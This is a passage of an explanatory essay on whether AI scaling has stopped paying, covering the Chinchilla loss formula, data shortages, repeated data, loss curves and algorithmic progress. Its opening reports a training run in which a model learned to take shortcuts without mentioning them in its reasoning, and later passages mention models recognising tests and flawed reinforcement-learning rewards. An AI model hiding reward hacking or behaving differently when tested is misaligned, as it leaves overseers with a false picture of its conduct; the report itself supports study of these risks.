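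*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. This happened within a single training run, so the cause was training rather than size. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

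Such problems make it hard to say how safe a model is overall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because the disclosures about incidents in security tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

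METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that assessment in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but it called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. It based its agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, whether through size or better training.

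## Where adding scale stops paying

Scaling can stop helping in three ways. The loss can approach a floor, so that even a huge increase in parameters and data barely lowers it. The loss can keep falling without the model gaining new abilities. Or the model can keep gaining abilities without getting better at what people want from it. These can happen at different scales, and people who argue about whether AI progress has stalled often don't say which one they mean.

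### The floor under the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results, which led to the Chinchilla model, with the formula

L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token (units based on the natural logarithm). The study's practical advice was to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives the computation in the table.

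| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | A / Nᵃ | B / Dᵇ | Loss | Loss by a 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.84 |

Each row takes 10,000 times as much computation as the one above it. With the published constants, the first step lowers the loss by 0.67 nats, which nearly doubles the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token. The second step lowers the loss by 0.17 nats and raises that probability by about 18 percent. A third step would raise it by 4 percent. Tenfold increases in both parameters and data roughly halve the part of the loss above the floor, however large the model already is, so each gain is smaller than the last.

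The floor, E, corresponds to L₀ in Liu and Gore's formula, the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. Its value depends on the text as well as on the formula. A mathematics textbook that people find hard can still have a lower floor than a rambling personal blog, because each step in the textbook follows from the last.

Nobody has measured E directly, and estimates of it differ. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed much of DeepMind's data from a graph and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The refit is more believable because it agrees with DeepMind's own advice on the ratio of tokens to parameters. For the amount of computation used to train Chinchilla, the refit gives an optimal ratio of about 18 tokens per parameter, while the published constants give about 90. The exponent of one-third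 that Liu and Gore proposed for data lies between the published and refitted values of b.

The difference between the two fits hardly matters for models of the size DeepMind trained. But for the 10-trillion-parameter model, the published constants predict a loss of 1.75, which is below the lowest loss possible under the refit. Both fits match almost the same experiments well.

### When the text runs out

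That model would also need 200 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, give or take a factor of three. Developers may reach that limit sooner than the table suggests, because they can save on running costs by training a smaller model on more text. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that companies train frontier models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

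The obvious remedy is to use the same text more than once. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that this can do surprising damage. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In one set of models, 90 percent of the tokens were new and the other 10 percent came from a small sample repeated many times.

The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. Repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times raised an 800-million-parameter model's loss on new text nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model. Repeating a larger sample a few times, or a tiny sample very many times, did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in between, the model is just able to memorise the sample, but only by using much of its capacity. The loss on the repeated text approached zero at about the point where the damage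 peaked, which fits that explanation.

The researchers then looked at induction heads, which are circuits of two attention heads that continue a pattern by copying. If "Mr Dursley" has appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mr", the circuit finds the earlier "Mr" and copies what followed it. To test copying, the researchers gave the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel eleven times in a row. When only 3 percent of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied no better than models with a third as many parameters. Their general loss was at most as bad as that of a model 15 percent smaller. The heads also became worse at finding the earlier match, with scores that fell, on average, to those of a model 32 percent smaller.

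A circuit that works for any text got much worse, even though the number of parameters and training tokens stayed the same and the loss changed little. This result bears on whether scale produces good internal structure.

Later work was kinder to repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, repeated whole datasets evenly instead of repeating one small part heavily, in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Four passes over the data were almost as good as four times as much new text. They fitted the value of repetition with

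effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text and 40 passes about 15 times. However many passes a developer makes, the total never exceeds 16.4 times. In the Chinchilla formula with its published constants, even that maximum would only cut the data term to a little under half.

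Repeating text therefore only postpones the shortage. It may also work less well for large models, which memorise more easily. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that a model the size of GPT-3 might suffer from seeing text just twice, although they expected less harm with longer training. Patel and Han note that a developer who filters the web very strictly ends up making dozens of passes over what is left, and that a larger, messier dataset then works better. Companies also train on model-written text. Patel and Han did not test whether this can replace human text without making models worse, but they consider the question crucial for future progress.

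### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had argued that better prediction requires understanding, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to be useful. At a conference that December, he attributed the levelling off to a limited supply of text, since computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. Reuters also mentioned the cost of large training runs, equipment failures and electricity shortages.

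For these reasons, further scaling would be difficult or expensive, but none of them implies that the scaling formula had stopped working. The formula itself predicts that gains will get smaller and cost more.

Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as a step forward in pretraining and said it responded without reasoning first. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. By then OpenAI was also making models more capable by using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train them to write out long chains of reasoning. It released the resulting models as o1 and o3.

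OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), later published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that help to judge the dispute. They give the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply, presents these losses alongside Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score.

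| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But o3 scored 22 points higher with practically the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

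People who said scaling had hit a wall were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI, but the models kept getting more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that, except in the larger GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the progress in that time came from training done after pretraining.

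The loss then began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the rate at about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the plateau was mostly an engineering failure at one company. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. The loss of Anthropic's models, measured on different text, also fell faster in 2026, which makes an artefact less likely.

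Models also began to solve famous math problems. Pachocki connects the start of these results with a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is decisive evidence against a general capability wall at the 2024 level, but it doesn't show that pretraining alone would have been enough, because the 2026 models had both a lower loss and far more reinforcement learning.

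The timing of progress also points to reasoning training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. A later post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* looks at each company separately and finds that each sped up only once, by about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Plausibly, each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning.

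### How much of the progress was scale

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped discover the scaling laws, but he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶.

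According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that "most" is consistent with the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more. Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A company can therefore depend heavily on computing power without putting most of it into one training run.

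Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from test results. Tests become too easy within a few years, so old and new models often have none in common. The researchers placed models and tests on one scale, using

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

where C is the model's capability, d the test's difficulty and s how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two models that never took the same one. The researchers then asked how much capability came from extra training computation and how much from better methods. In a summary with the same title, Epoch AI puts the result at about six times less computation each year for the same capability.

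Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If this rate and the rate of improvement from methods applied to the same models, they would multiply to about 26-fold a year, with methods supplying 55 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This figure is rough, but *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar guess of perhaps 60 or 80 percent.

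The sixfold estimate is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly rate between 16-fold and 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, compared with an older estimate of threefold for pretraining. The method tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach a given capability. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of computation for what they could do and so make later models look very efficient. This is a good reason to prefer the lower estimates for progress in the best methods, though the higher ones may describe how fast other developers can catch up.

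"Algorithmic progress" also includes better training data. Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined factor of about 44, or less than twofold a year. The experiment excluded reinforcement learning, which accounts for some of the gap between that rate and sixfold. The small size of the runs may account for more of it, because Patel and Han think better designs helped mainly by making much larger training runs workable.

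Some methods barely help a small model but help a large one a lot. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Suppose a company adopts this design and also scales up from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ operations. The design seems to have contributed a factor of 1.1 if the company adopts it before scaling up, and a factor of 4 if it adopts it afterwards. The final model is the same either way, so there is no single correct answer to how much of its ability came from scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is a real example, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

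All this makes the phrase "scale alone" hard to apply to actual models. The constants in the Chinchilla formula are specific to one design, one training method and one kind of text. Scale alone would mean increasing N and D while keeping those constants fixed. Much of the progress since 2022 came from changing the constants, or from reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't cover. If a 2026 model represents a concept more clearly than a 2022 model, its size is only one possible explanation. Families like Pythia, whose models share data and design, are still the fairest test of scale, though the models are now old and small.

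### Better prediction and what people want

The loss may keep falling as forecast, but it measures only how well a model predicts a particular body of text. Developers first trained on web text because it was available, though few wanted a system that predicts random web pages. Millidge points out that this mismatch matters little at first. A weak model that gets better at predicting the web also gets better at grammar, common facts and simple arithmetic, which are useful for nearly everything. Later improvements come increasingly from learning forum habits, celebrity gossip and advertising copy, and only a tiny share comes from learning new mathematics. Mathematical ability still improves along with web prediction, but very slowly.

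Suppose a model needs 100 examples to learn a certain proof technique, and the technique appears once in every 10 billion tokens of web text. The model needs a trillion tokens of that text to learn it. If developers select or commission text in which the technique is a thousand times as common, a billion tokens are enough. Training on such text is one reason a recent small model can outperform a much larger old one, and it may explain part of the gain that Patel and Han attribute to data.

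Choosing the training text only helps with things that can be shown in text. For honesty or caution, developers mostly rely on later training, and Anthropic has some encouraging evidence about that stage. 机器之心 reports an automated audit of four Claude models that went through that training together. The misalignment score, where lower is better, was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining did better. Kaplan says this is because they generalise better from the alignment training.

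Four models is a very small sample, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have lowered its score. If the trend is real, it supports the claim that better pretraining makes alignment training more effective, but not that pretraining could replace it.

Scaling reinforcement learning is more worrying because its rewards can leave out part of what developers want, as in the traffic simulations. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that heavy training can amplify the effects of a flaw in one of them. He fears that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models. More computation would then make models more capable but worsen some of the properties developers want.

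### What a loss curve can forecast

Forecasters can use a loss curve to predict, with some confidence, the loss of a somewhat larger model with the same design and the same kind of data. Companies do this routinely, and Kaplan says the loss also helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the loss still tracks performance well in practice, although it measures prediction rather than success at tasks. A steady fall in loss is good evidence that pretraining is still working.

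Predicting particular abilities is much harder. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news, but the curve doesn't show what they would be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. As with the pronoun after "Janelle", improvements on rare tokens barely change the average. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a proof, improving the prediction of each of those tokens by one nat lowers the average loss by only 0.0001, too little to see on the chart.

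The date when OpenAI's loss will reach 0.70 is also uncertain. From 0.732 in November 2026, it would get there by early February 2027 at the recent rate, but not until about May 2028 at the earlier one. Which date is more likely depends on whether the acceleration came from faster research or from a backlog that OpenAI has now used up. Capability may not follow the same timetable. METR, Cotra and Denain's organisation, also found that capability scores had sped up much less than the loss, 机器之心 reports.

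A forecaster also cannot rank companies by their published losses. Anthropic's best internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has a loss of 0.732, but the companies measured them on different text. Even within one company, changing how text is divided into tokens can change the loss.

The curve could also become less informative if companies use it to set limits on training. Pachocki proposes that they agree not to go below certain losses until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan points out that a developer could change the end of pretraining so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as capable. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.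 If the curve flattens in 2027, a forecaster will need to know what the companies decided before concluding that scaling has stopped working.
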